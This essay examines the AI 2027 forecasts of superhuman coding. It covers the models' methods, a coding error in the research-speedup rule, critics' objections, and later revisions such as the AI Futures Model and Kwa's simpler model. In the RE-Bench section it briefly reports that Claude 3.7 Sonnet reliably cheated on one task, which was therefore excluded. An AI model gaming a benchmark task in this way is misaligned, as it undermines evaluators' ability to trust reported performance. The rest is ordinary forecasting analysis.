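| Growth curve | With the published speedup rule | With the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 6 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
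| Exponential | 0.2 seconds | 0.01 seconds |

After the correction, the superexponential curve is about four times too high instead of sixteen times, while the exponential curve falls from half the target to about a fortieth of it. The project describes the same reversal in its own graphs, where the corrected superexponential curve fits much better and the exponential one fits worse for the three earliest AIs but better from 2024 onwards.

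The project says the improved fit is largely luck, because nobody had run a backcast before publication, and that running one would have exposed the error. The exponential curve's earlier good fit was also accidental. Its doubling time is much shorter than the historical average, so it should fall too steeply going back in time, but the faulty rule happened to compensate.

### What the estimates of past multipliers can test

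The project also checked the intended rule against past values of the multiplier. Nobody had measured these, so it collected estimates from six people before looking at the new backcast. They were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the project through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The project set the multiplier for GPT-2 to 1 and took the geometric mean of the six speedup estimates for each later AI. This gave a multiplier of 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

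The project then drew the intended curve from 1.09 at Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 8.5 after another 60 months of progress, and extended it backwards. It found that the curve stayed within the uncertainty of the six people's estimates, though it did not match them exactly.

This test is easy to pass, because the intended formula keeps every past multiplier between 1 and 1.09, and the estimators would presumably also have put most of theirs in that range. Half of the estimators contributed to AI 2027 and the other half worked with the project, so their agreement with the model shows only that it now matches the group's beliefs. Only a measurement of how much AI had actually helped researchers could show whether those beliefs were correct. The backcast was still very useful for finding the error, because the published version failed even this easy test.

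In an appendix, the project fitted the curve only to its estimates for the past, 1.0008 for GPT-3 and 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then extended it 60 months into the future. It thought the result looked good for such a simple method. But the future value depends heavily on tiny differences in the past estimates. If we count the 57 months between the two releases as 57 months of progress, the curve reaches a multiplier of about 14. Raising the GPT-3 estimate from 1.0008 to 1.002 lowers this to about 6. No one can tell whether GPT-3 sped up AI research by 0.08% or by 0.2%, so this method cannot help us choose between Lifland's 8.5 and Jurkovic's 5.5.

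### How much weight the early measurements deserve

The AI Futures Project also argues that forecasters should not rely too heavily on any backcast of the time horizon. METR's trend combines three collections of tasks with different properties. For the oldest AIs, the trend depends on Software Atomic Actions, single-step tasks that take people a few seconds. The project considers these a different kind of task from the longer ones in HCAST and RE-Bench. It gives much less weight to results from before GPT-3.5, and somewhat less to GPT-3.5 itself. An 80% horizon of two seconds for GPT-3 seems wrong to the project, which thinks the figure should be essentially zero.

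There is a good case for this, because choosing the right file from a short list has little in common with finishing a day's engineering work, and a forecast of superhuman coding doesn't have to account for both.

But most of the evidence for distinguishing the curves comes from the early AIs. For GPT-2's release date, the highest and lowest of the four horizons in the table differ by a factor of several hundred. For March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the four horizons range from about 20 to 75 seconds, roughly a factor of four. METR's error bars are often just as wide, so the later data can barely distinguish the curves. Anyone who discounts the early points also has to discount the superexponential curve's improved fit.

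The same reasoning weakens METR's seven-month doubling time, which critics of the model often prefer, because that estimate includes the early AIs too. The reasoning also makes the exponential curve's poor backcast less of a problem, since someone who thinks growth moved to a faster exponential in 2024 would expect a 4.5-month doubling time to fail for earlier years. But the model doesn't include such a change, so a modeller who holds this view should say when the new trend began and test the curve only from that date.

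### Whether the recent speedup counts twice

Johnson objected that the forecasters used the same evidence for both sources of acceleration. If AI was already speeding up research as much as the model assumed, he argued, that alone would explain why METR's time horizons had recently grown faster, and the forecasters could not also use that faster growth to justify a superexponential curve. He added that figures from Epoch AI, one of the forecasters' own sources, showed no acceleration in algorithmic progress. He first said that this progress had slowed, then corrected himself to say that its rate was constant but its share of all progress was falling.

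Lifland answered that the two mechanisms are distinct. AI help with research makes effective compute grow faster, while the superexponential curve describes how much the horizon lengthens for a given increase in effective compute. Either could exist without the other, so he saw no reason to leave one out and asked Johnson to argue against each separately.

Lifland is right that the two mechanisms are distinct, but the more of the faster progress one explains, the less is left for the other, so the size of the research speedup matters. Shortening the doubling time from METR's long-run seven months to the model's 4.5 requires progress to become 56% faster. The published rule, run backwards with Jurkovic's inputs, implies that progress sped up by 52 to 67% between early 2022 and 2025. By the model's own rule, then, AI's help with research explains the whole increase and leaves nothing for a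 superexponential curve to explain.

With the intended rule, AI help raised the overall speed by at most 5% over the same period, which explains almost none of the rise and would be too small to notice in Epoch AI's figures. Johnson's criticism was correct for the code he examined, but fixing the error resolves most of it. The rise could still have another cause, such as a one-time gain from agent training.

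### A forward-looking test and the later models

Johnson proposed testing the assumed speedup against future progress by tracking how quickly AI developers reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance, since AI help is supposed to speed up this reduction. He preferred this measure to scores on METR's tasks because companies can train for benchmarks.

The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did, in significant part because it has AI speeding up research less before that point. A revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also accounts for developers having to train an AI before they can benefit from software improvements. It adds a way to forecast coding automation from coding uplift, a measure of how much AI helps with coding. The forecasters are less uncertain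 about the uplift that full automation would require than about the time horizon it would require, and they expect a superexponential trend to matter much less to this method's result.

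## The RE-Bench fit and the guessed gaps

The research speedup is also part of the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the method Lifland trusted more. When critics attacked the time-horizon-extension model, the AI 2027 team replied that it was only the simpler of their two methods, and that its assumptions mattered less in the other. titotal rejected this defence because he thought the benchmarks-and-gaps model was in many ways worse, since the added complications in a model need to be justified.

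Lifland preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps model because the time-horizon-extension model accounts for the messiness of real work only by raising the required horizon. He and Jurkovic instead list the differences between METR's tasks and work at an AI company, and estimate how many months AI will need to overcome each one.

### From a benchmark score to a superhuman coder

The model starts with RE-Bench, where a score of 1.0 matches METR's reference solution to a task. The median human expert scores 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best AI score, about 0.6, counting the best of its several attempts at each task. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven tasks, one because an AI could succeed at it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

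The forecast treats RE-Bench as saturated when an AI averages a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts and is roughly what the forecasters think the best human would average. After that, the AI's time horizon has to grow until it can complete month-long software projects with clear instructions and automatic tests. Six further gaps separate this AI from a superhuman coder. The table gives each forecaster's median in months at the 2024 pace of progress, with 80% ranges in brackets.

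| Step | What the AI must now manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of up to 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Vague goals and no tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several connected codebases | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
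| Specialisation | The company's own projects | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation draws a length for each step and adds them up. The draws are correlated, so a run with one long gap tends to have others. The simulation then applies the research speedup and subtracts the lead of internal systems over public ones, as in the time-horizon-extension model.

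### Where the logistic curve levels off

To estimate when AI would saturate RE-Bench, the forecasters fitted a logistic curve to the record scores. This is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential, bends and then levels off at a ceiling L:

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s is the score at time t, k sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula is approximately

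s(t) ≈ L · e^(−k·t₀) · e^(kt)

Well before its midpoint t₀, a logistic curve with ceiling L and growth rate k is approximately the exponential L · e^(k(t − t₀)). Early data can therefore determine k and the product L · e^(−k·t₀), but not L and t₀ separately. A ceiling twice as high gives the same early curve if the midpoint comes ln 2/k later. The ceiling noticeably affects the scores only once growth has begun to slow, and with noisy data even an apparent slowdown may be due to chance.

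titotal showed this by fitting the curve to the RE-Bench scores with the ceiling left free. The best fit said AI had already nearly reached the maximum. He did not believe it, and his point was that the data alone cannot locate the ceiling.

Lifland and Jurkovic chose the ceiling themselves, drawing it from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The fit then put saturation sometime in 2026. They originally wrote, in text preserved in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, that changing the upper bound "doesn't change the forecast much", since a change of 0.25 moved the date by about half a year. titotal replied that the pair had only tried ceilings well above the target of 1.5; a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach that target.

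Rearranging the formula shows how the date depends on the ceiling. The time to go from a score of 0.6 to 1.5 is

[ln(1.5 / (L − 1.5)) − ln(0.6 / (L − 0.6))] / k

If the steepness stays the same, this gives the following times relative to a ceiling of 2.0.

| Ceiling | Time from 0.6 to 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 12% shorter |
| 2.0 | – |
| 1.75 | 26% longer |
| 1.67 | 42% longer |
| 1.55 | Twice as long |
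| 1.5 or lower | Never |

The 1.67 in the table is the average, across the seven tasks, of the midpoints of METR's estimates of the highest achievable score. Lifland and Jurkovic cite this average when they explain why they set saturation at 1.5, a level they wanted to be sure was possible. A few lines later they centre the ceiling on 2.0, which makes 1.5 easier to reach. Their distribution for the ceiling also puts about 2% of its weight below 1.5.

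In a comment under titotal's critique, Lifland replied that it made no sense to give weight to a fit with a ceiling of 0.5 when reference solutions score 1.0 and higher scores seem possible. He agreed that 2.0 was a guess but thought it better than no fit. He is right to reject 0.5, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 0.6, and knowledge of the tasks is a good reason to rule out a ceiling. But this doesn't answer titotal's objection, since titotal had not proposed 0.5 either. Once the forecasters supply the ceiling, the fitted date is partly their own estimate, and the published interval of about a year reflects only their uncertainty about its value.

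Reasoning from S-shaped curves can go wrong even when the maximum score is known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a forecast for SWE-bench Verified, where the best score at the start was 72%. Some forecasters argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores are on the steep part of the curve. The median forecast was 88%, but the result was 81%.

### A fit that the simulation does not use

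The exact ceiling matters little for the published forecast because the simulation doesn't use the fitted date. When titotal read the code, he found no function that used the RE-Bench data. Each forecaster had instead typed in a range for the saturation date.

| Source | 80% range for saturation |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 |
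| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

titotal first called this a clear falsehood in the write-up, saying that it left the saturation date out of its summary of the inputs. He then learned that the ranges were in a table in the RE-Bench section, so he withdrew the charge and apologised. He still thought that the text implied that the fit fed into the model, and that the forecasters should have made the difference very clear.

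The AI Futures Project accepted that the text was not fully clear. It added a sentence saying that the fit had informed but not determined the ranges, and it limited the claim about the upper bound to the values it had tried. It denied having misled anyone, arguing that it had explained in the write-up why it adjusted the fit, and that the forecasters' ranges would not have differed from each other if they had all come from one curve.

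A careful reader could have worked this out. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the fit to be slightly too fast because the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new record, but that only explains choosing a later date. Lifland's range is consistent with this reason, ending four years later than the fitted one. Jurkovic's range starts and ends earlier than the fitted one, and according to titotal its peak in the second half of 2025 lies outside the fit's 80% interval. The RE-Bench data therefore had little influence on this part of the model.

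### The time horizon step

The forecasters also had to estimate the time horizon, doubling time and research speedup at the moment of saturation, which the simulation uses as inputs. Lifland guessed that an AI scoring 1.5 would succeed at 60% of eight-hour tasks. In METR's data, going from 50% to 80% reliability makes the horizon about five times shorter, so to go from 60% to 80% he divided eight hours by roughly 3.5, which gave a horizon of about 2.5 hours.

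Both men estimate that the horizon must then reach between 8 and 1,000 hours, with a median of 89. titotal found it odd that they agreed exactly on this, when their thresholds in the other method differ by a factor of about 80. This is partly because Lifland's ten-year threshold in that method includes an allowance for messy real work, which the gaps cover in this method.

The step takes about five doublings. The forecasters' median estimate is that the doubling time falls from about 4.5 months in March 2025 to three months at saturation, partly because a superexponential trend would have shortened it. titotal objected that the simulation uses the three-month figure in every run, including exponential runs, where the doubling time should stay the same. Those runs are in effect superexponential until saturation and exponential afterwards.

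The forecasters had another reason for the reduction, which applies whatever the shape of the curve. They thought an AI on METR's trend would meet some of the milestone's requirements before its time horizon was long enough. They did not say how much of the reduction came from each reason. Five doublings take about 24 months at the original pace and 15 at the reduced one, so this choice could change the exponential case by up to nine months. The AI Futures Project later said it had been trying to cover both shapes with a single estimate, and agreed that this was not ideal. It thought the effect on the results was small because the time horizon step mattered little in this method. That seems inconsistent with the table, where the step is Lifland's largest, at about two fifths of his total.

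titotal also noticed that the estimates for saturation did not fit the starting point. At three months per doubling, going from 15 minutes to about 2.7 hours (the median of Lifland's range) takes around ten months. Lifland's median allowed about 1.8 years. titotal compared the exponential version to AI progress freezing for two years and then carrying on as before.

The project's explanation is that the two horizons are based on different people's working times. METR times competent people, while the benchmarks-and-gaps model assumes top experts. Lifland and Jurkovic made that assumption clear only in a December 2025 edit. The project thinks the same AI would have a horizon perhaps five times longer on METR's scale. That adds more than two doublings and extends the ten months to about 17, much closer to Lifland's date. However, Jurkovic's median allowed only about a year, so the correction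 makes his estimates less consistent, even though it improves the consistency of Lifland's.

### How the forecasters estimated the gaps

The forecasters estimated the remaining gaps directly and explain their reasoning in the appendix. For engineering complexity, Lifland judged that the larger codebases amounted to a fourfold increase in lines of code, or two doublings. In METR's tasks, the number of lines grows in proportion to the time horizon, so he assumed three months per doubling, the horizon doubling time he was using, and got six months. He then halved this because the AI would not have to improve in other ways at the same time.

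titotal pointed out that three months was already the doubling time at saturation. By the time the AI reaches this gap, its horizon has doubled several more times, and in a superexponential run the doubling time should have fallen to 1.2 months. He counted eight doublings, but the forecasters' medians are only about five apart, which gives roughly 1.7 months. The inconsistency is real, and the project granted that he might be right, but it is small. Correcting it would shorten Lifland's gap from three months to a little under two, and only in the superexponential runs.

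The estimates for feedback loops are less secure. Lifland first estimated that an AI would need 1 to 18 months of progress to make up for losing its repeated, scored attempts. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real projects are much harder to evaluate, and then by 10 to 50%, because much of the progress would already have happened in earlier steps. He got a product of roughly 0.8 to 45 months from OpenAI's o3-mini and used that range. If the three factors are independent lognormals, the product is about 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of 4.2 months instead of 6.

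Jurkovic estimated the whole feedback gap at 12 to 24 months and expected earlier steps to have closed about half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. For his final estimate, he widened the range to 0.5 to 18 months, especially at the lower end, which also lowered the median to 3 months.

Lifland has corrected his reasoning about cost and speed. He had not properly separated running each AI faster from running more copies. In the December 2025 edit, he and Jurkovic report that the right calculation gives 0.7 years (about 8 months) from RE-Bench data and 1.9 years from Epoch AI's price data, both longer than Lifland's original median of 6.9 months.

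FutureSearch's gaps are much longer. Its forecasters worried that training an AI on very large codebases might require synthetic data that would be hard to produce. FutureSearch's *AI 2027* adds that programmers use vast knowledge of their organisation and coworkers to make trade-offs, and that the scenario may underestimate how much this slows AI down.

titotal said little about the individual gaps, which he considered outside his expertise, beyond noting that nobody can validate guesses about a technology that does not exist yet. *Comments on AI 2027* makes a historical objection to the whole approach. People are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, so once AI has closed the gaps on a list, they discover new ones. A reply in the same discussion says it was usually clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would not be nearly enough, though it concedes that some people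 once thought a machine that mastered chess would need general intelligence. The model's "other" row is meant to cover this risk, but Lifland's median for everything he might have missed is less than half a year.

### Whether the second method supports the first

Lifland's medians from the two methods are 16 months apart, and Jurkovic's are in the same year. This agreement adds little support, because both methods use the same METR trend, growth-shape probabilities and faulty speedup rule, and both rely on the judgement of the same two people. titotal found that removing the research speedup from the benchmarks-and-gaps model delayed Lifland's median by four years.

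The method avoids one criticism of the time-horizon-extension model. With only five doublings left, a superexponential curve takes about 12 months and an exponential one 15, so the singularity barely affects the date. titotal accepted that changing the probability of superexponential growth makes little difference here, though he attributed this partly to the shortened doubling time.

FutureSearch's median forecast was 2032 and Lifland's was 2028 because they guessed different gaps. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters roughly agreed with the AI Futures Project about when AI would saturate RE-Bench, and they expected a shorter time horizon step than Lifland did. But their other gaps add up to about 62 months, and his add up to less than 25. The method therefore cannot confirm a date around 2027 or 2028 without independent evidence about the size of the gaps.

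Lifland conceded in his first reply that the model perhaps should not have included RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizon paper. The May 2025 revision still included it. The project later agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, blamed time pressure, and dropped it from the rebuilt model. That model extends the time horizon trend and lets users add a single undivided gap. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes how, by mid-2026, the forecasters were combining three ways of estimating when AI would automate coding, each choosing their own weights.

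## How far the forecast moved when errors were fixed and assumptions changed

Some faults that critics found in the timelines model barely affect its forecast, while others move it by years. The effects are most clearly documented for the time-horizon-extension model with Lifland's inputs, because the AI Futures Project reran it with the corrections and published the results in late 2025.

| Version of the time-horizon-extension model | Lifland's median | Chance by the end of 2027 |
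|---|---|---|
| Original, April 2025 | August 2027 | About 55% |
| Original with only the speedup error fixed | About May 2028 | – |
| May 2025 revision | 2029 | – |
| All corrections and improvements | November 2029 | About 30% |

The corrections almost doubled the predicted wait, from a median of 28 months after publication to 55. They include everything the project accepted from Johnson and titotal, plus a few smaller improvements of its own. Fixing only the coding error that made AI speed up research too much, too early, adds nine months. Most of the rest came with the May revision, which delayed the start of superexponential growth in most runs. That revision also moved the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps model from December 2028 to 2030.

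In June 2025, before the project had found the speedup error, Lifland wrote on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo that titotal's critique was not strong enough to change their overall median significantly. He later edited the comment to say that a significant change was plausible. He had also written that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. That claim held up better, since a 30% chance is still serious, though the corrected model no longer makes their arrival by 2027 more likely than not.

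The project calls the shift substantial but normal for a young field. Kokotajlo cites a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whose median estimate of the computation needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. The project also cites Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, where correcting some key parameters seems to bring the median for transformative AI forward from around 2040 to around 2030. These cases make the AI 2027 errors look less unusual, but they are also a reason to expect further errors of several years in any model of this kind, including the corrected AI 2027 model.

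### Switching off the two sources of acceleration

In the spring 2025 exchange, Johnson claimed that the superexponential curve and the research speedup completely determined the headline result. He thought that anyone who had varied the inputs systematically would have seen this and told readers prominently. Lifland agreed that more such tests would have been better, but guessed that they would have led to similar conclusions about how plausible 2027 was.

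The formulas are simple enough to check Johnson's claim by hand. The table uses Lifland's central inputs and a start date of 1 April 2025, and varies only the growth curve and the research speedup.

| Research speedup | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| As published | December 2026 | July 2028 |
| With the coding error fixed | May 2027 | May 2029 |
| None | July 2028 | August 2031 |

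The AI Futures Project gives January 2027 and September 2028 for the published version. The dates in the first row are one or two months earlier because the calculation leaves out the expected slowdown in hiring and computing power.

Removing either source of acceleration from the model delays the superhuman coder by about 19 months. Removing both delays it by 56 months, much more than the sum of the separate delays. Faster research shortens the time needed for all remaining progress, so it also shrinks the difference between the two curves. Removing one assumption at a time therefore understates how much the early date depends on the two together.

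Johnson was right that the two assumptions are important but went too far in dismissing everything else. With both assumptions switched on, replacing Lifland's ten-year threshold with Jurkovic's 1.5 months changes the date by only four months. But raising the first doubling time from 2.5 months to 9, the two ends of its 80% range, moves the superexponential result from March 2026 to July 2028.

Lifland ran a version of the test on his revised model and reported in June 2025 that someone who was very confident that growth was not inherently superexponential, but agreed with his other modelling choices, should still give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The revised models gave about 25% to 40% with superexponential growth included. But the revised model still contained the speedup error, so the corrected figure without superexponential growth would be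 lower.

The research speedup matters even more in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, where titotal found that removing it delays Lifland's median by about four years. Giving the shrink fraction a range moved the simpler method's median by only a month.

### Assumptions that come before the parameters

The blogger nostalgebraist objects to the structure of the AI 2027 models. As other participants in the forum discussions summarise his argument, someone who did not already accept the case for a near-term intelligence explosion has no reason to accept it after seeing the models, because their structure assumes the disputed claims and the parameters only determine when the consequences arrive. He had made a similar criticism of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which forecast transformative AI from the amount of computation needed to train something like a human brain.

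The time-horizon-extension model shows what he means. A sceptic can choose a long doubling time, a high threshold and a low research speedup, but the horizon keeps doubling in every run. Even the subexponential runs eventually reach Lifland's ten-year threshold. No choice of parameters makes AI stall for lack of a new idea. Nor can the parameters make a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks fall far short of what real engineering requires while leaving the rest of the model in place. Anyone who expects either outcome has to reject the model, because changing its inputs can't represent their view.

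In a message to nostalgebraist, later shared in the discussion, Lifland denied that the project's takeoff model, which covers the period after the superhuman coder, assumes a software-driven intelligence explosion. A substantial share of its simulations contain no such explosion, and in the slowest tenth, superintelligence arrives after 2100. Users could enter their own best guesses and get a probability below 50% for such an explosion. He accepted that the project had not given priority to sceptics with detailed reasons for their views, and said he often had the same reaction to other groups' models, disagreeing with the framework and not just the settings.

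This answers the strongest version of the objection, since the takeoff model allows slow outcomes, but it does not address the concern that the framework leaves out the most important obstacle. Wide distributions can also hide this problem, because a run that finishes in 2100 after slow progress is very different from a world in which progress stopped.

Some evidence suggests that the modelling did more than formalize what its authors already believed. Lifland says that it first shortened his own timelines and then somewhat lengthened them, and that it was a large part of why Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028. A stronger test is to change the model's structure and see whether the forecast changes, which the project did when it rebuilt the model.

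### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaces both earlier methods and the separate takeoff model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. This is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which also has to be much faster and cheaper, so the dates for the two milestones are not interchangeable. Later stages model how AI acquires research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) and then improves itself without human researchers.

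The model still extrapolates METR's time horizons to a threshold. It relates them to effective compute, which grows as companies use more computing power and improve their software. If investment, chip production or hiring slows, effective compute and the time horizon both grow more slowly. AI help with research makes both grow faster.

The largest conceptual correction was to account for diminishing returns to research. In the AI 2027 model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. The AI Futures Project says it had not realised it was making this assumption. It now treats new ideas as harder to find once the easy ones are gone.

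A standard equation for this, used in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), is

S′ = R · S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, S′ is how fast it is rising, R is the amount of research being done and β measures how quickly improvements become harder. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

S′/S = R · S^(−β)

If β is zero, the growth rate depends only on R, and doubling R doubles it permanently, as in the AI 2027 model. If β is positive, the extra research raises software efficiency, S, and the higher S then slows growth. In the long run, doubling R makes S 2^(1/β) times what it would have been, and the growth rate returns to its earlier path.

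Suppose β is 0.5 and software efficiency would otherwise grow fivefold a year. Permanently doubling research would then eventually make software four times as efficient as it would have been, a gain equal to about ten months of progress. Under the old assumption, the same doubling would cut six months from every later year of progress.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement offered Moore's law as a precedent. Better computers have helped engineers design better chips for decades, but transistor density grew only exponentially. The reader called this a weak argument, and it is, because computers never replaced the chip designers. But it does show that a technology can speed up its own development without its growth rate rising, if each improvement is also harder to find than the last.

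The project put the model on a public website where anyone can change the inputs. The front page has the five most influential parameters, and another page is for sensitivity analysis. This partly addresses Johnson's complaint, since readers no longer need to edit code to find out which assumptions most affect the result.

### Where the five-year shift came from

With all inputs at Lifland's central values, the rebuilt model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. That is about five years later than the time-horizon-extension model's date with superexponential growth (January 2027) and a little over three years later than its date with exponential growth (September 2028). Lifland considers the superexponential comparison closer because his central case in the rebuilt model is also superexponential. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

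| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for various parameters | 1 year |
| Less speedup from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as an input to research | 1 year |

The two years in the second row reflect both diminishing returns and a smaller estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The coding error explains only half of the difference in that estimate. The other half remains because the rebuilt model gives a smaller estimate than even the formula Lifland had intended.

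New measurements explain very little of the shift. About 0.6 years of the first row comes from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's inputs predicted. This calculation ignores 50% horizons, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had done well. According to the project, better modelling changed its members' views more than the evidence from the intervening months did.

At least three years of the five-year shift come from how the model represents research, which supports nostalgebraist's emphasis on structure. No user of the original model could have found them by adjusting its listed inputs one at a time. The rebuilt model gives a 9% chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date, compared with 50%, by definition, in the old model. The same group, with largely the same view of AI, produced both figures nine months apart.

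The direction of the change counts in the project's favour, though, because a group that only wanted mathematics to justify an early date would hardly have published a model that made the date five years later. The new date is also close to the 2032 that FutureSearch's forecasters got in April 2025, for different reasons, by entering longer gaps into the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

The forecasters' personal views moved less than the model's forecast did. Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder had been 2030 when his preferred model gave December 2028. He had added the extra time mainly to allow for unknown problems, and in December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. His own estimate was again later than the new model's, mid-2032 rather than late 2030, to allow for further unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He allowed less for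 mistakes this time because the project had tested the new model more thoroughly.

Kokotajlo told a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog that the shift for him was more like 2027 to 2029, because he and Lifland prefer different parameters. He also said in the same discussion that his median at publication had been 2028, so his own view moved by about a year. Reports that the group delayed its forecast by three to five years describe how a model's output changed with one person's settings, and they overstate how far the group's members changed their minds.

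### Setting the growth factor to 1

The forecasters set the rebuilt model's growth factor d (1 minus the shrink fraction) slightly below 1. If d is exactly 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. The table shows how raising d to 1 changes the forecast.

| Settings | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's, superexponential | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's, exponential | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's, exponential with the recent four-month doubling time | 2030 |
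| Web tool, exponential, as reported by one user | 2042 |

The first three dates come from Kokotajlo's own account of the model, published by the AI Futures Project. Removing superexponential growth moves his forecast five years later, but then using the recent doubling time moves it four years earlier. The forecast therefore depends about as much on how long the faster trend since 2024 lasts as on whether horizons will eventually become infinite. Kokotajlo leaned towards thinking the faster trend was temporary.

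He also doubted that he should keep the other inputs fixed. Someone who switches to an exponential probably has a different idea of what a time horizon measures, and might then require a shorter or longer one for automated coding. This caution is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test, because a critic cannot easily say what the model predicts under a different view if changing one input justifies changing another.

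The last row comes from a participant in the discussion of titotal's critique who changed the parameter on the website. Much of the eight-year gap between this result and Kokotajlo's 2034 is probably due to the required horizon. The website's default was about 130 years, rounded from Lifland's 125. A threshold that high delays the forecast only slightly on a superexponential curve but much more on an exponential one, especially because computing power in the model grows more slowly by the late 2030s, so each doubling takes longer. Disagreement about the threshold therefore affects the forecast much more when d is set to 1.

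One reader argued that Lifland's required horizon was too high for a different reason: METR tests AIs with fairly basic tools, while a company would give them software that breaks a large project into parts, checks each part and saves progress. The reader added that an AI might build such software for itself. Lifland replied that METR had since tried other tools and become somewhat more confident in its results, but that lowering the required horizon a bit would be reasonable. He had left this out because the effect seemed too small to be worth estimating. A small effect is more plausible for a superexponential curve than for an exponential one.

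### A forecast without time horizons

The range METR reports for d alone, 2028 to 2049, comes from a note by Thomas Kwa, lead author of the time horizon paper. He suspects the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to settle the value of d, so he built a smaller model that doesn't use time horizons. It has 8 parameters, compared with the 33 he counts in the AI Futures Model.

His model directly predicts f, the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate. He assumes that people remain the bottleneck on the other tasks, so if AI does half the work, the people can concentrate on the remaining half and get through it twice as fast. The speedup in labour is 1/(1 − f), a relationship known as Amdahl's law. The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and approaches 100% without reaching it:

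f = σ(v · (log E − log E₅₀))

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI automates half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with E. The logarithms are natural, so raising automation from 50% to 73% takes an e^(1/v)-fold increase in effective compute.

The METR note puts f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. In a rough calculation using the middle of both ranges, reaching 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the note's current rates, software efficiency grows fivefold and computing power 2.6-fold each year, so effective compute grows 13-fold. AI would then automate 99% of the tasks after about 5.7 years, in the second half of 2031. Automation speeds this up, and slower growth in computing power after 2029 delays it. The full simulation gives a median in 2032.

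The forecast does not include a superexponential time horizon, a separate model of research taste, or a point at which AI automates everything. Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. He suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Kwa's result is good evidence that an early-2030s date does not require the disputed curve, but weaker evidence that the date is right. He spent about 15 hours on his model, which is based on the AI Futures Model, and he calls its parameter values educated guesses, drawn partly from other timelines models. In the rough calculation above, moving 1/v across its range changes the date from early 2029 to mid-2034. Kwa wanted to test the model against past data but thought this was probably impossible because AI automated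 so little research before 2025.

Other methods give similar dates. The AI Futures Project extrapolated leading AI companies' annual revenue, which was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, and found that revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Epoch AI's GATE model, which estimates the computing power needed for AI from comparisons with the brain, gives 2034 with its central inputs. These methods don't depend on METR's tasks, but like Kwa's they assume that recent growth continues for years, which is the assumption that matters most to a sceptic who expects progress to stall.

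### How much a few months of new data changed

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would move his forecast earlier if benchmark trends kept their current pace or sped up, although he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely. The trends did not slow, and in its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved the medians about 18 months earlier, after it had new data and had cut one required time horizon from three years to one.

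The cut from three years to one cannot explain most of the change. It removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take a little over six months at the recent four-month pace and less on a superexponential curve. The rest must come mainly from the new data and the estimates the forecasters revised in response. A forecast should move when the evidence changes, and this one moved in the direction Kokotajlo had said it would. But a few months of measurements reversed a sizeable part of the delay the rebuilt model had introduced, which suggests that neither date was precise to within a year or two.

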